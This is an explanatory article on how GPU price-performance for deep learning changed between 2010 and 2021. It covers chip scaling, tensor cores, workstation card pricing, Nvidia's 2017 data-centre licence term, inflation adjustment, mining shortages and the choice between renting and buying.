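The RTX 3080 offered 13.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the GTX 580. Price-performance rose 4.2-fold in the eight years from the GTX 580 to the RTX 2080 Ti, then 3.2-fold in the two years to the RTX 3080. The RTX 2080 Ti's high price makes the last step look larger, but even the RTX 2070 Super, a $499 card from 2019, delivered only 18.2 GFLOP/s per dollar, 5.7 times as much as the GTX 580. The measured improvement is therefore less than half as large if the comparison ends in 2019 instead of 2020.

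The price of a GFLOP/s fell from 32 cents on the GTX 580 to 2.3 cents on the RTX 3080. Over the same period, the launch price of the fastest gaming card rose from $499 to $1,499, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia Ampere's new flagship RTX 3080 costs just $699, launches September 17*. The fastest card in 2020 had 22.5 times the performance of its 2010 counterpart for three times the price, or 7.5 times the performance per dollar. The RTX 3080 had 84% of the RTX 3090's peak performance for 47% of its price, so most of the extra $800 paid for memory.

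Much of the rise came from new, more expensive tiers above the old ones. Guru3D's *The Technology and Specs* noted that the GTX 680 used a chip that would normally have gone into a mid-range product. Nvidia still sold the card at the old top price of $499, and a year later it put a larger chip of the same generation in the $999 GTX Titan. In 2020, the new RTX 3070 also cost $499, but its chip was 25% smaller than the GTX 580's.

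Server cards became more expensive too. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch price of each year's fastest Nvidia server card doubled about every 3.4 years between 2007 and 2025.

### Where the extra arithmetic came from

Peak performance depends on the number of arithmetic units and the clock speed. The RTX 3080 had 17 times as many units as the GTX 580, but its clock was only 11% faster. *NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 580* (Smith, 2010) gives the chip size and transistor count for the older card, and NVIDIA gives them for the newer one. These figures can be used to break down the number of units further.

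| | GTX 580 | RTX 3080 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 5.8 million | 45 million | 7.8 |
| Chip area | 520 mm² | 628 mm² | 1.21 |
| FP32 units per billion transistors | 171 | 308 | 1.80 |
| Clock speed | 1.544 GHz | 1.710 GHz | 1.11 |
| FP32 peak (product of the above) | 1.58 TFLOP/s | 29.8 TFLOP/s | 18.8 |

Smaller transistors were by far the largest source of the gain. They let designers fit more units on a chip, and each transistor used less energy when it switched. The GTX 580 delivered 6.5 GFLOP/s per watt and the RTX 3080 delivered 93, a 14-fold improvement. At the GTX 580's efficiency, a card with the RTX 3080's peak performance would have drawn about 4,600 watts.

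Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process with a length in nanometres (nm), but the labels no longer measure any particular part of a transistor. The GTX 580 was made on a 40 nm process and the RTX 3080 on an 8 nm process. If transistors had shrunk in proportion to the labels, 25 times as many would have fitted in the same area, because density grows with the square of the reduction in length. The actual increase was 7.8-fold.

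Manufacturers can also get more performance from the same manufacturing process as they learn to use it. According to Smith, the GTX 480, which Nvidia launched at $499 in 2010, had a high rate of defects. Nvidia sold it with one of its 16 groups of units switched off, so that it could still use chips with a flaw in one group. By November, Nvidia had reworked the design and could sell the GTX 580 with all 16 groups on and a 10% faster clock. Peak performance rose 18% in about eight months, with no change in launch price or process.

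The next process, 28 nm, lasted from 2012 to 2015, so cards from those years show how much designers gained without smaller transistors. The GTX Titan of 2013 and the GTX Titan X of 2015 both cost $999, drew 250 watts and used 28 nm chips. *High-Performance Hardware for Machine Learning* (Dally, 2015), a conference tutorial by a Stanford professor who also worked at Nvidia, lists the Titan X with 3,072 units and 12 GB of memory. The Titan X had twice the Titan's memory and about 40% higher peak performance at boost clock.

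In 2017, the GTX 1080 Ti, built on a 16 nm process, had 72% higher peak performance than the Titan X at the same power and cost $300 less. Most of the gain came from a 47% faster clock, as it had only 17% more arithmetic units. Over the whole decade, though, clock speed barely changed. It had fallen in 2012, when Nvidia stopped running the arithmetic units at twice the speed of the rest of the chip. The GTX 680 had three times as many units as the GTX 580, each about a third slower, which doubled peak performance and reduced power use.

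Memory improved more slowly than computing speed. From the GTX 580 to the RTX 3080, bandwidth per dollar rose 2.8-fold and memory per dollar 4.8-fold. To keep every arithmetic unit busy, a program had to do about 33 operations for each number it moved to or from memory on the GTX 580, and about 157 on the RTX 3080.

### FP16 and tensor cores

Designers can also get more arithmetic from a chip by storing numbers with less precision. An FP32 number has 24 significant binary digits, and an FP16 number has 11. A multiplier circuit combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. By that estimate, an FP32 multiplier should be (24 / 11)², or about 4.8, times the size of an FP16 multiplier. In Dally's figures for a 45 nm process, an FP32 multiplier occupies 7,700 square micrometres and an FP16 multiplier 1,640, a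 ratio of 4.7.

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 multiplication and addition | 1.5 | 3,000 |
| FP32 multiplication and addition | 4.6 | 11,884 |
| Reading a 32-bit number from off-chip memory | 640 | – |

An FP16 multiply-add uses about a quarter of the area and a third of the energy of an FP32 one. Reading a number from off-chip memory uses about 140 times as much energy as an FP32 multiply-add. FP16 reduces that energy too, because each number has half as many bits to move.

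Less exact numbers can stop a network from learning. Training makes very small changes to the weights, and FP16 has an error of about 0.05%. If a change is much smaller than that relative to the weight, the result rounds back to the old value. Dally suggests multiplying in 16 bits but adding the products in 24 or 32 bits. He also describes stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that small changes survive on average.

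Nvidia introduced FP16 arithmetic at double the FP32 rate on the P100 server card in 2016. Gaming cards did not get this at first. The GTX 1080 Ti, released in 2017, did FP16 arithmetic at 1/64 of its FP32 rate, or about 0.18 TFLOP/s. Its owners could store numbers in FP16 to save memory, but had to convert them to FP32 to calculate quickly.

Tensor cores followed in 2017 on the V100. In each tick of the clock, one of the V100's tensor cores takes two 4 × 4 matrices of FP16 numbers, A and B, multiplies them, and adds a third matrix, C:

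D = A × B + C

Each of the 16 numbers in D is the sum of four products and a number from C. That takes four multiply-adds, so the whole step takes 64, or 128 operations. The V100 had 640 tensor cores, and the fastest version ran at 1.53 GHz:

640 × 128 × 1.53 billion ≈ 125 trillion operations per second = 125 TFLOP/s

That is about eight times the FP32 peak of the card's 5,120 standard units. Tensor cores also move fewer numbers around the chip. Standard units need three inputs for each multiply-add, or 192 inputs for 64 of them. A tensor core needs only 48, because it reads each of the three matrices once and uses every number in A and B four times. A network's other steps still run on the standard units.

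C and D can be in FP32, which avoids most of the rounding problem when the core adds up products. The table uses this mode, the usual one for training. The V100's price is a rough reseller price because Nvidia did not publish one.

| Card | FP32 peak (GFLOP/s per dollar) | Tensor-core peak, FP16 with FP32 sums (GFLOP/s per dollar) |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | 16.2 | No tensor cores |
| V100 | About 1.4 | About 11 |
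| RTX 2080 Ti | 13.5 | 54 |
| RTX 3080 | 42.6 | 85 |
| RTX 3090 | 23.7 | 47 |

The RTX 2080 Ti delivered less FP32 arithmetic per dollar than the GTX 1080 Ti, but programs that used its tensor cores could get more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar as on the older card. Over the decade, peak arithmetic per dollar rose 27-fold from the GTX 580 in FP32 to the RTX 3080 on tensor cores, twice the increase for FP32 alone.

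### When a higher peak did not mean faster training

The GTX 680 had about twice the GTX 580's peak performance at the same price. According to Engadget's *Kepler comes of age* (2012), Nvidia showed a single GTX 680 running a graphics demonstration that had needed three GTX 580s a year earlier. This is weak evidence because Nvidia arranged the demonstration, and neural networks ran slower on the GTX 680 than on the GTX 580.

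Coates and colleagues, who built the Stanford cluster, measured matrix multiplication at 1,080 GFLOP/s on a GTX 680 and 1,221 GFLOP/s on an older GTX 580 that was overclocked, or set to run faster than its standard speed. The GTX 580 was also 10% to 15% faster at the three main calculations for training their network. The GTX 680 reached 33% of its peak. The GTX 580's result was 77% of its standard peak, but the true share was somewhat lower because overclocking raised the peak by an unknown amount.

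One cause was how the GTX 680 assigned work to its units. The units were in groups of 192, and each group had four schedulers, the circuits that start instructions. Each scheduler could always start one instruction on 32 units, which occupied 128 units in total. The other 64 had work only when a scheduler could also start a second instruction that did not depend on the first. A program without such pairs could reach at most two thirds of the peak. The GTX 580 did not need such pairs.

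This does not explain why the GTX 680 reached only a third. It also had the same memory bandwidth as the GTX 580 and half as much of the fast on-chip memory that threads share, which probably made it harder to supply data for twice as much arithmetic. Software may also account for some of the gap. Coates and colleagues wrote that good code increasingly required expert knowledge of each chip design, and that larger matrices might have run faster.

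So this group's work did not benefit from the apparent doubling of price-performance in 2012. The GTX 680 had other advantages. It drew 195 watts instead of 244, and some versions had 4 GB of memory, including those in the Stanford cluster.

The RTX 30 series doubled its FP32 peak in a different way. Programs also do integer arithmetic, for example to calculate memory addresses. In the previous generation, the RTX 20 series, each block of units could do 16 FP32 operations per clock cycle on one set of circuits and 16 integer operations on another, counting a multiply-add as one operation. In the RTX 30 series, the second set could do either 16 integer or 16 FP32 operations per cycle. The card can reach its FP32 peak only when the second set does no integer work.

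Suppose a program does r integer operations for every FP32 operation, with r no greater than 1. An RTX 20 block needs 1/16 of a tick per FP32 operation, and does the integer work at the same time. An RTX 30 block shares 32 slots per tick between the two kinds, so it needs (1 + r)/32 of a tick. The speed-up per block, at the same clock speed, is therefore:

speed-up = (1/16) / ((1 + r)/32) = 2 / (1 + r)

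The new block is twice as fast as the old one when there is no integer work, 1.33 times as fast with one integer operation for every two FP32 operations, and no faster with equal numbers of each. NVIDIA advertised the RTX 3080 as up to twice as fast as the RTX 2080 in games, although its FP32 peak was 2.8 times as high. Hexus' *GA102 as GeForce RTX 3080* concluded that the new peak mattered less for games than for programs dominated by floating-point work.

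This affects comparisons with the RTX 20 series more than comparisons with the GTX 580, whose units also did both floating-point and integer arithmetic. The GTX 580's peak therefore also assumes no integer work, so the 13.4-fold improvement over the decade compares peaks based on the same assumption. The sudden jump between 2018 and 2020, however, comes partly from how the RTX 20 cards divided their circuits between the two kinds of arithmetic.

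Matrix multiplication consists mostly of multiply-adds, so an FP32 training program could benefit more than a game could. But anyone already training on tensor cores gained much less. Comparing the RTX 3080 with the RTX 2080 Super, which it replaced at the same price of $699, shows the difference.

| | RTX 2080 Super | RTX 3080 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 peak (TFLOP/s) | 11.2 | 29.8 | 2.7 |
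| Tensor-core peak, FP16 with FP32 sums (TFLOP/s) | 44.6 | 59.5 | 1.3 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 496 | 760 | 1.5 |
| Memory (GB) | 8 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Power (W) | 250 | 320 | 1.3 |

NVIDIA advertised 2.7 times as much tensor-core throughput. That figure relies on sparsity, a feature that skips multiplications by zero. It works only if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers in a matrix are zero, which is not true of an ordinary network during training. Without sparsity, throughput rose by a third.

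### What workstation and server buyers paid for

Nvidia sold similar chips, and sometimes the same ones, on much more expensive cards. Quadro cards were for professional desktop computers and Tesla cards were for servers, although the Tesla C2050 also fitted in a desktop. The table adds peak performance in FP64, a 64-bit number format with about 16 significant decimal digits.

| Card | Announced | Launch price | FP32 peak (TFLOP/s) | FP64 peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Power (W) | FP32 GFLOP/s per dollar |
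|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla C2050 | Nov 2009 | $2,499 | 1.03 | 0.52 | 3 | 144 | 238 | 0.41 |
| Quadro 6000 | Jul 2010 | $4,999 | 1.03 | 0.52 | 6 | 144 | 204 | 0.21 |
| Tesla K40 | Nov 2013 | None (about $5,500) | 5.0 | 1.7 | 12 | 288 | 235 | About 0.9 |
| Tesla P100 | Apr 2016 | None (about $5,700) | 9.3 | 4.7 | 16 | 732 | 250 | About 1.6 |
| Tesla V100 | May 2017 | None (about $10,000) | 14 | 7 | 16 | 900 | 250 | About 1.4 |
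| Quadro RTX 6000 | Aug 2018 | $6,300 | 16.3 | 0.51 | 24 | 672 | 295 | 2.6 |

The C2050 began shipping in 2010. The P100 and V100 rows are for the versions that plug into an ordinary expansion slot. These were slightly slower than the versions for specially designed servers.

Nvidia published no launch prices for single K40, P100 or V100 cards. Server makers and resellers set their own prices, and large customers negotiated, so the figures in brackets are rough. Del Sozzo and colleagues found release prices for only 68 of the 102 server cards they studied. Nvidia did set prices for complete machines. Its DGX-1 server with eight V100s cost $149,000 in 2017, or about $18,600 per card, including a share of the rest of the server.

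In every period, gaming cards offered far more FP32 arithmetic per dollar than the more expensive Tesla cards. The GTX 580 delivered about eight times as much per dollar as the C2050, and the GTX 1080 Ti about ten times as much as the P100. The Tesla cards had other advantages, whose value depended on the work.

Scientific simulations often need FP64 precision because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. The C2050 did FP64 arithmetic at half its FP32 rate. The GTX 580's chip could have done the same, but Nvidia limited the card to one eighth, as Smith notes. Nvidia then lowered the rate on gaming cards to 1/24 on the GTX 680, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 680 Review*, and to 1/64 on the RTX 3080. The RTX 3080 could do about 0.47 TFLOP/s in FP64, less than the C2050 ten years earlier. The GTX Titan was an exception among gaming cards, with FP64 at a third of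 its FP32 rate.

The GTX 580 delivered about 0.40 FP64 GFLOP/s per dollar, compared with 0.21 for the C2050, so a laboratory that could spread its simulation over several cards might have done better with gaming cards. By 2017 the order had reversed, and the P100 delivered about 0.8 compared with 0.5 for the GTX 1080 Ti. Gaming cards' weak FP64 performance did not matter for deep learning, because neural networks do not need FP64.

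Electrical noise or radiation occasionally flips a bit in memory. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits, which let the card repair a single flipped bit and detect some larger errors. On the C2050, the check bits took up an eighth of the memory, leaving 2.6 GB of the 3 GB. This protection matters for a bank or a weather service that needs every result to be right. A single flipped bit in a neural network's weight usually does little harm because later training can correct it, but a flipped bit in the exponent can make the number enormous and ruin the training run.

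Nvidia's workstation and server cards offered more or faster memory than its gaming cards. The Quadro 6000 had four times the memory of a standard GTX 580. From 2016, Nvidia's main server cards used high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of chips with a very wide connection to the GPU. The P100 could move 732 GB per second, about 50% more than the GTX 1080 Ti's 484 GB, though its FP32 peak was lower.

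NVLink, which Nvidia introduced with the P100, let GPUs exchange data much faster than through the computer's expansion slots. This mattered to companies that trained one network on hundreds of cards. The server version of the V100 could transfer up to 300 GB per second in total over its links. NVLink later appeared on some gaming cards, but a pair of RTX 3090s could exchange only 112.5 GB per second, and the RTX 3080 didn't have it.

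The RTX A6000, a workstation card with the same type of chip as the RTX 3080 and 3090, ran its tensor cores at full speed when they added up products in FP32, while the other two cards ran theirs at half speed. Its FP32 peak was only 9% higher than the RTX 3090's, but it reached 154.8 TFLOP/s in the tensor-core mode normally used for training, compared with 71 for the RTX 3090. It also had twice the RTX 3090's memory. At about $4,650, however, it delivered less tensor-core throughput per dollar in that mode (33 GFLOP/s, compared with 47 for the RTX 3090).

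Two cards from 2018, the Titan RTX and the Quadro RTX 6000, show roughly how much buyers paid for features beyond the main specifications. Both had the same chip, with 4,608 units, a peak of 16.3 TFLOP/s, 24 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 672 GB per second. The Titan cost $2,499 and the Quadro $6,300. The extra $3,800 paid for error correction, drivers certified by makers of professional design software, and Nvidia's support for business customers, few of which would have made a neural network train faster.

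### The licence term of 2017

The large price gap gave companies good reason to fill servers with gaming cards. In December 2017, Nvidia changed its licence to forbid data centres from using its GeForce and Titan drivers, the software that lets a computer use those cards. It made an exception for blockchain processing, the calculations behind cryptocurrencies.

The restriction applied to the driver, not the card, but CUDA programs cannot run without Nvidia's driver, so an owner who followed the licence could not use the cards for deep learning in a data centre. Nvidia said that it had not designed GeForce and Titan cards for the heat and continuous use of crowded server racks. Heat is a real concern, since even four gaming cards in one case can overheat and slow down. But Nvidia's explanation doesn't account for why the licence allowed blockchain processing, which also runs cards continuously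 at full load. The restriction also protected sales of cards that cost up to ten times as much for similar FP32 performance.

The licence did not define a data centre. Nvidia said it did not intend to stop researchers from using the cards for non-commercial work, or for other research below data-centre scale, so a student with a card at home or a laboratory with a few desktop machines could keep using them. The GeForce prices in the first table no longer applied to cloud companies. In late 2018, the cheapest way to buy about 14 TFLOP/s of FP32 performance was an RTX 2080 Ti for $999, but a company renting out that performance from a data centre had to consider a Quadro RTX 6000 at $6,300 or a V100 at about $10,000.

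## What buyers paid: inflation, shortages and resale

Because of inflation, a launch price of $499 was worth less in 2020 than in 2010. Adjusting launch prices for inflation raises the improvement in arithmetic per dollar between the GTX 580 and the RTX 3080 from 13-fold to 16-fold. Resale prices can make a much bigger difference. At eBay prices in spring 2021, the RTX 3080 offered only about four times as much arithmetic per dollar as the GTX 580 had at launch.

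### Converting 2010 dollars to 2020 dollars

The Consumer Price Index (CPI) tracks the prices of things US households buy, such as food, housing and fuel. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects prices from about 25,000 shops and other businesses and about 4,000 homes, according to its monthly news release *Consumer Price Index* (2010). It sets the average for 1982 to 1984 at 100. The index was 218.803 in November 2010, when the GTX 580 went on sale, and 260.280 in September 2020, when the RTX 3080 did, according to the bureau's *Historical Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)*.

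To restate an old price in newer dollars, multiply it by the ratio of the two index values:

$499 × 260.280 / 218.803 = $499 × 1.190 = $594

The RTX 3080 cost $699, which is 40% more than the GTX 580 in nominal terms but only 18% more in real terms. Dividing peak performance by the real prices gives the real improvement:

GTX 580: 1,581 GFLOP/s / $594 = 2.66 GFLOP/s per dollar

RTX 3080: 29,768 GFLOP/s / $699 = 42.6 GFLOP/s per dollar

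42.6 / 2.66 = 16.0

The nominal improvement was 13.4-fold, and multiplying it by 1.190 gives the same 16.0. The base month affects the prices but not this ratio. In November 2010 dollars, for example, the RTX 3080 cost $588.

The table applies the same method to the other gaming cards, using the index for the month in which each was released.

| Card | Released | CPI | Launch price | Price in September 2020 dollars | GFLOP/s per 2020 dollar |
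|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 | Nov 2010 | 218.8 | $499 | $594 | 2.7 |
| GTX 680 | Mar 2012 | 229.4 | $499 | $566 | 5.7 |
| GTX Titan | Feb 2013 | 232.2 | $999 | $1,120 | 4.2 |
| GTX 980 | Sep 2014 | 238.0 | $549 | $600 | 8.3 |
| GTX 1080 Ti | Mar 2017 | 243.8 | $699 | $746 | 15.2 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | Sep 2018 | 252.4 | $999 | $1,030 | 13.1 |
| RTX 3080 | Sep 2020 | 260.3 | $699 | $699 | 42.6 |
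| RTX 3090 | Sep 2020 | 260.3 | $1,499 | $1,499 | 23.7 |

After adjusting for inflation, the GTX 980 cost almost the same at launch as the GTX 580, although its launch price was $50 higher. The price of the fastest gaming card tripled over the decade without adjusting for inflation, and rose 2.5-fold in real terms.

### How inflation changes growth rates

Real and nominal growth in price-performance are related as follows:

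1 + real growth = (1 + nominal growth) × (1 + inflation)

Real growth in price-performance is roughly nominal growth plus inflation when both rates are small. From the GTX 580 to the RTX 3080, nominal price-performance grew by 30.2% a year and consumer prices rose by 1.8%, so real price-performance grew by 32.6%. The gap between real and nominal growth is wider when inflation is higher. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025 grew by 49% a year in real terms and 45% in nominal terms.

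For doubling times, the rule is:

1 / real doubling time = 1 / nominal doubling time + 1 / doubling time of consumer prices

At 2% inflation, consumer prices double in 35 years, so a nominal doubling time of 2.46 years for GPU price-performance becomes 2.30 years in real terms, a difference of only two months. Inflation changes the figures for slower trends by much more. AI Impacts estimated from street prices that a GFLOP/s became ten times cheaper in about 17 years after adjusting for inflation, or about 19.5 years in nominal terms at 1.75% inflation.

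### Why not use a price index for chips?

After some debate, Our World in Data chose to adjust graphics card prices in its series using the CPI, which also covers groceries and rent, because it shows what else the buyer could have purchased with the same money. Changes in computer prices hardly affect the index. Computers and related equipment made up 0.262% of the CPI in December 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Measuring Price Change in the CPI*, so halving their prices would lower the whole index by only about 0.13%.

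Statisticians remove quality improvements from official price indexes for computers and chips, so these indexes don't track what buyers paid. For the computer part of the CPI, price collectors regularly switch to newer models, and analysts subtract the value of improvements in the processor, memory, storage, video card and monitor. If a $1,000 computer replaces another $1,000 computer but contains parts worth $100 more, the index records a 10% price fall. This helps explain why official computer prices nearly always decline. Counterpoint Research counted only two periods in 15 years when they rose year on year, one at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic and the other during a memory shortage.

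Adjusting prices with such an index would cancel the improvement that price-performance is supposed to measure. Suppose a graphics card index exactly tracked the cost of FP32 arithmetic, falling from 100 in November 2010 to 7.44 in September 2020. It would convert the GTX 580's $499 to $37, and the card would then seem to have delivered 42.6 GFLOP/s per dollar, the same as the RTX 3080.

Analysts can also count the improvement twice. A laboratory that spent $10,000 on cards in 2010 and again in 2020 could buy 13.4 times as many FLOP/s the second time. Adjusting the spending with a chip index would already count the 2020 purchase as 13.4 times as much "real" hardware. Multiplying that by the rise in FLOP/s per dollar would wrongly give a 180-fold increase.

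### How fast quality-adjusted chip prices fell

Economists disagree about how to adjust prices for quality, even for ordinary CPUs. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) studied Intel's desktop processors from 2000 to 2013. Their preferred estimate was that prices fell by 42% a year between 2009 and 2013. According to the US Producer Price Index, which tracks the prices producers receive, processor prices fell by only 6% a year over the same period.

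The official index tracked the price of each chip over time. This worked while Intel cut the prices of old chips when better ones came out. Every desktop chip Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, but only about 20% of those introduced after 2009 did. If an old chip keeps its original price and a faster one comes out at the same price, the index shows no change.

Graphics cards can cause the same problem. Nvidia launched both the GTX 580 and the GTX 680 at $499. If the older card had stayed at that price, an index of this kind would have shown no improvement, although the newer card had twice the peak FP32 performance.

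Byrne and colleagues instead used a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality and then measures how much prices changed for chips of equal quality. In its simplest form, the calculation fits this equation to chips from two neighbouring years:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(benchmark score) + c × year

The variable year is 0 for the first year and 1 for the second. The coefficient b measures how much more buyers pay for a faster chip, and c measures the change in price at a fixed score. If c is −0.545, for example, prices fell by 42%, because e^−0.545 = 0.58.

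A fall of 42% a year means that a dollar buys 72% more quality each year, but not necessarily 72% more calculations, because fast chips carry a large premium. If doubling the benchmark score more than doubles the price, a doubling in speed enters the index as more than a doubling in quality. Two other figures in the study give a cruder estimate of the change in price per unit of performance. Benchmark scores that account for multiple cores rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, and the posted prices of new chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. Together, these imply that the price per unit of performance fell by about 31% a year.

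The estimate also depends heavily on how the index measures quality. When Byrne and colleagues used technical specifications such as clock speed instead of benchmarks, the measured price declines slowed sharply after 2004, much as they did in the official index. They preferred benchmarks because Intel had stopped raising clock speeds but was still making its chips faster in other ways. However, their main benchmark measured the speed of a single core. A benchmark that runs on all the cores at once gives a decline of about 30% a year for 2009 to 2013, and a model with both benchmarks and seven technical specifications gives about 9%.

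The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2018) began using hedonic adjustment for desktop processors in January 2018, based on specifications such as the number of cores, clock speed and cache size. In *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, Adams and Sawyer found that the simple method of comparing years gives more stable results when there are few chips to compare, but may be more biased.

These findings show that a quality-adjusted index would add a large new source of uncertainty, but they are about CPUs and can't establish how fast graphics cards improved. Anyone can check FLOP/s per CPI-adjusted dollar, although it leaves out much of what makes a card useful.

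### Buyers outside the United States

Buyers outside the United States also have to consider the exchange rate. AlexNet's team, for example, worked in Toronto, and the Canadian dollar fell from about 99 US cents in November 2010 to about 76 cents in September 2020. At those rates, the GTX 580 launched at about C$504 and the RTX 3080 at about C$920, before tax. Nominal price-performance therefore improved about 10-fold in Canadian dollars, compared with 13.4-fold in US dollars. Calculating the real improvement for a Canadian buyer requires adjusting for Canadian consumer prices rather than American ones.

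### Discounts and used cards

Cards often become cheaper after launch. A price cut in 2008, for example, raised the GTX 280's performance per dollar by 30%. A second-hand card at half its launch price offers twice the performance per dollar it did at launch. Studies that use only launch prices don't capture either effect.

New cards also reduce the value of old ones, by an amount that depends on the buyer's software. In September 2020, a used RTX 2080 Ti would have had to sell for about $316, less than a third of its launch price two years earlier, to match the RTX 3080's FP32 performance per dollar. For someone training on tensor cores, the equivalent price was about $634.

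A lack of software support can make a card obsolete before its speed does. Dettmers (2020), a deep learning buying guide that its author has updated since 2014, still recommended the GTX 580 in March 2015 but withdrew the recommendation five weeks later. The card didn't support Nvidia's cuDNN library, so it was no longer much of a bargain, even second-hand.

### Cryptocurrency miners

At times, prices rose after launch instead. Some cryptocurrencies rely on mining, in which computers race to find a number that passes a mathematical test, and the winner receives new coins. GPUs suit this work because they can test many numbers at once. Most Bitcoin miners had switched from GPUs to purpose-built chips by about 2013, but miners of other currencies still favoured GPUs.

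The first of three major shortages came in late 2013 and early 2014, when people bought AMD cards to mine Litecoin. AMD's Radeon R9 290X launched at $549 and sold for as much as $900 a few months later. The shortage probably had little effect on deep learning, because AMD cards could not run CUDA programs.

The shortage of 2017 and early 2018 affected Nvidia's cards too, mainly because of Ethereum mining. AI Impacts attributes a 2017 rise in the street price per GFLOP/s to demand from miners. By January 2018, shops were charging more than $1,000 for the GTX 1080 Ti, which had launched at $699. At $1,000 it delivered 11.3 GFLOP/s per dollar, 30% less than at its launch price. Nvidia asked retailers to put gamers first and suggested limiting each customer to two cards.

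The third shortage began as the RTX 30 series went on sale in late 2020. The cards sold out quickly, and many buyers could not get an RTX 3080 for $699. Miners were competing with gamers for cards while a worldwide chip shortage limited production. Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023) put the RTX 3080's average price on eBay above $2,000 in late February 2021, and prices were higher by May.

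The table shows average eBay prices from 28 April to 12 May 2021, as reported by Tom's Hardware. It also shows average prices from 3 June to 1 September on StockX, a resale site that checks that goods are new. The StockX prices come from *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022).

| Card | Launch price | eBay, spring 2021 | StockX, summer 2021 | GFLOP/s per dollar at launch price | GFLOP/s per dollar at eBay price |
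|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3070 | $499 | $1,421 | $1,103 | 40.7 | 14.3 |
| RTX 3080 | $699 | $2,235 | $1,661 | 42.6 | 13.3 |
| RTX 3090 | $1,499 | $3,140 | $2,308 | 23.7 | 11.3 |

At the eBay price, the RTX 3080 delivered less FP32 arithmetic per dollar than the GTX 1080 Ti had at its launch price four years earlier. Before adjusting for inflation, its advantage over the GTX 580 fell from 13.4 times to 4.2 times.

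Resale prices overstate what the average buyer paid, because some people bought cards at or near the launch price. Tom's Hardware estimated that eBay accounted for about 30,000 of the 2.8 million graphics cards sold in one quarter of 2021, or roughly 1%. The research firm Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners bought about 700,000, or 25% of the total.

Miners could justify these prices because the cards earned them money, an income that a student training neural networks did not have. Wilson gives an estimated revenue of $11.75 a day for an RTX 3080 in September 2021. Electricity would have cost about $0.92 a day, at 320 watts and 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the card would have earned back its $1,661 StockX price in about five months.

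Wilson found that graphics card prices followed the price of Ethereum's currency only weakly. If miners had bid up a card until mining no longer made a profit, a 1% rise in the currency should have come with a 1% rise in the card's price. The same-day rise was only 0.22% for the RTX 3080 and 0.19% for the RTX 3060 Ti, the two cheapest cards for their mining speed, and there was no clear link for the RTX 3070 or 3090. Currency movements explained only about 8% of the daily variation in the RTX 3080's price. Daily data may miss slower effects, but mining was probably not the only cause of the high prices.

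In February 2021, Nvidia halved the Ethereum mining speed of the new RTX 3060 and announced separate cards for miners. It later put similar limits on newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards. The RTX 3060, which launched at $329, still averaged $909 on eBay that spring, though Nvidia had accidentally released a driver in March that removed the limit.

Prices stayed high into the next year. The average graphics card sold on eBay cost $1,248 in January 2022 and $1,094 in February, according to Tom's Hardware. Prices eased after cryptocurrencies crashed, and Fortune (2022) reported in June that miners might be selling their spare cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

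### Renting instead of buying

Researchers could also rent GPUs by the hour from cloud companies. Dettmers compared a desktop computer with an RTX 3090, which cost $2,200, with a V100 of similar speed from Amazon at $2.14 an hour. The desktop drew about 450 watts, which cost 5.4 cents an hour at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Buying became cheaper after:

$2,200 / ($2.14 − $0.054) = 1,055 hours

That is 44 days of continuous use, but most people's computers are idle much of the time.

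| Share of time in use | Days until buying is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 5% | 879 |
| 10% | 439 |
| 15% | 293 |
| 35% | 126 |
| 60% | 73 |

Dettmers puts GPU utilization at 5% to 10% for most personal machines, over 35% for clusters shared by PhD students, and over 60% for company-wide research clusters. A group that shared its cards could therefore recover their cost several times faster than a student working alone.

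Shortages and resale values both change the break-even point. In February 2021, the median eBay price of an RTX 3090 was $2,889. At that price, the desktop would have cost about $3,590 and taken 478 days to break even at 15% use, instead of 293. An owner who bought at the launch price and later sold the card for $750 would have broken even after 193 days.

Researchers who could tolerate interruptions could save money by renting machines that the provider could shut down at any time. In July 2017, Google charged about $0.13 an hour for such a machine with 16 virtual CPUs, compared with $0.745 for a basic machine with a K80 GPU. The blogger minimaxir found that the GPU trained a small convolutional network more than twice as fast as any CPU machine in the test, but that each training run cost less on the 16-CPU machine. For people who could not afford a new card, Dettmers recommended buying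 a cheap used one to test ideas and renting faster GPUs for full experiments.

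## How fast price-performance improved, and why estimates differ

Published estimates of how long GPU price-performance takes to double range from about 1.5 to 5 years. Over a decade, a dollar would come to buy about 100 times as much arithmetic at the fastest rate and four times as much at the slowest. Estimates differ mostly because researchers measured different things. For FP32 arithmetic at launch prices, the doubling time in the 2010s was roughly 2.5 to 3 years if the period includes Nvidia's RTX 30 series of late 2020, and 3.5 to 4 years if it ends just before.

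### First attempts

In 2017, AI Impacts collected launch prices and peak FP32 performance from Wikipedia's lists of Nvidia and AMD graphics cards and Intel's Xeon Phi processors. The best price-performance on the market had improved at a rate between 3.2-fold in eight years and tenfold in ten years. That is a tenfold improvement every 10 to 16 years, or a doubling every 3.0 to 4.8 years.

As a check, AI Impacts used archived pages from PassMark, which publishes benchmark scores and prices. Each page listed the 50 cards with the best value at the time. AI Impacts tracked the card at the 95th percentile because the very top entries appeared and vanished in a way that suggested errors. Performance per dollar on PassMark's benchmark doubled every 3.7 years. The agreement between the two methods is encouraging because they measure performance differently, one in FLOP/s and the other by benchmark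 score.

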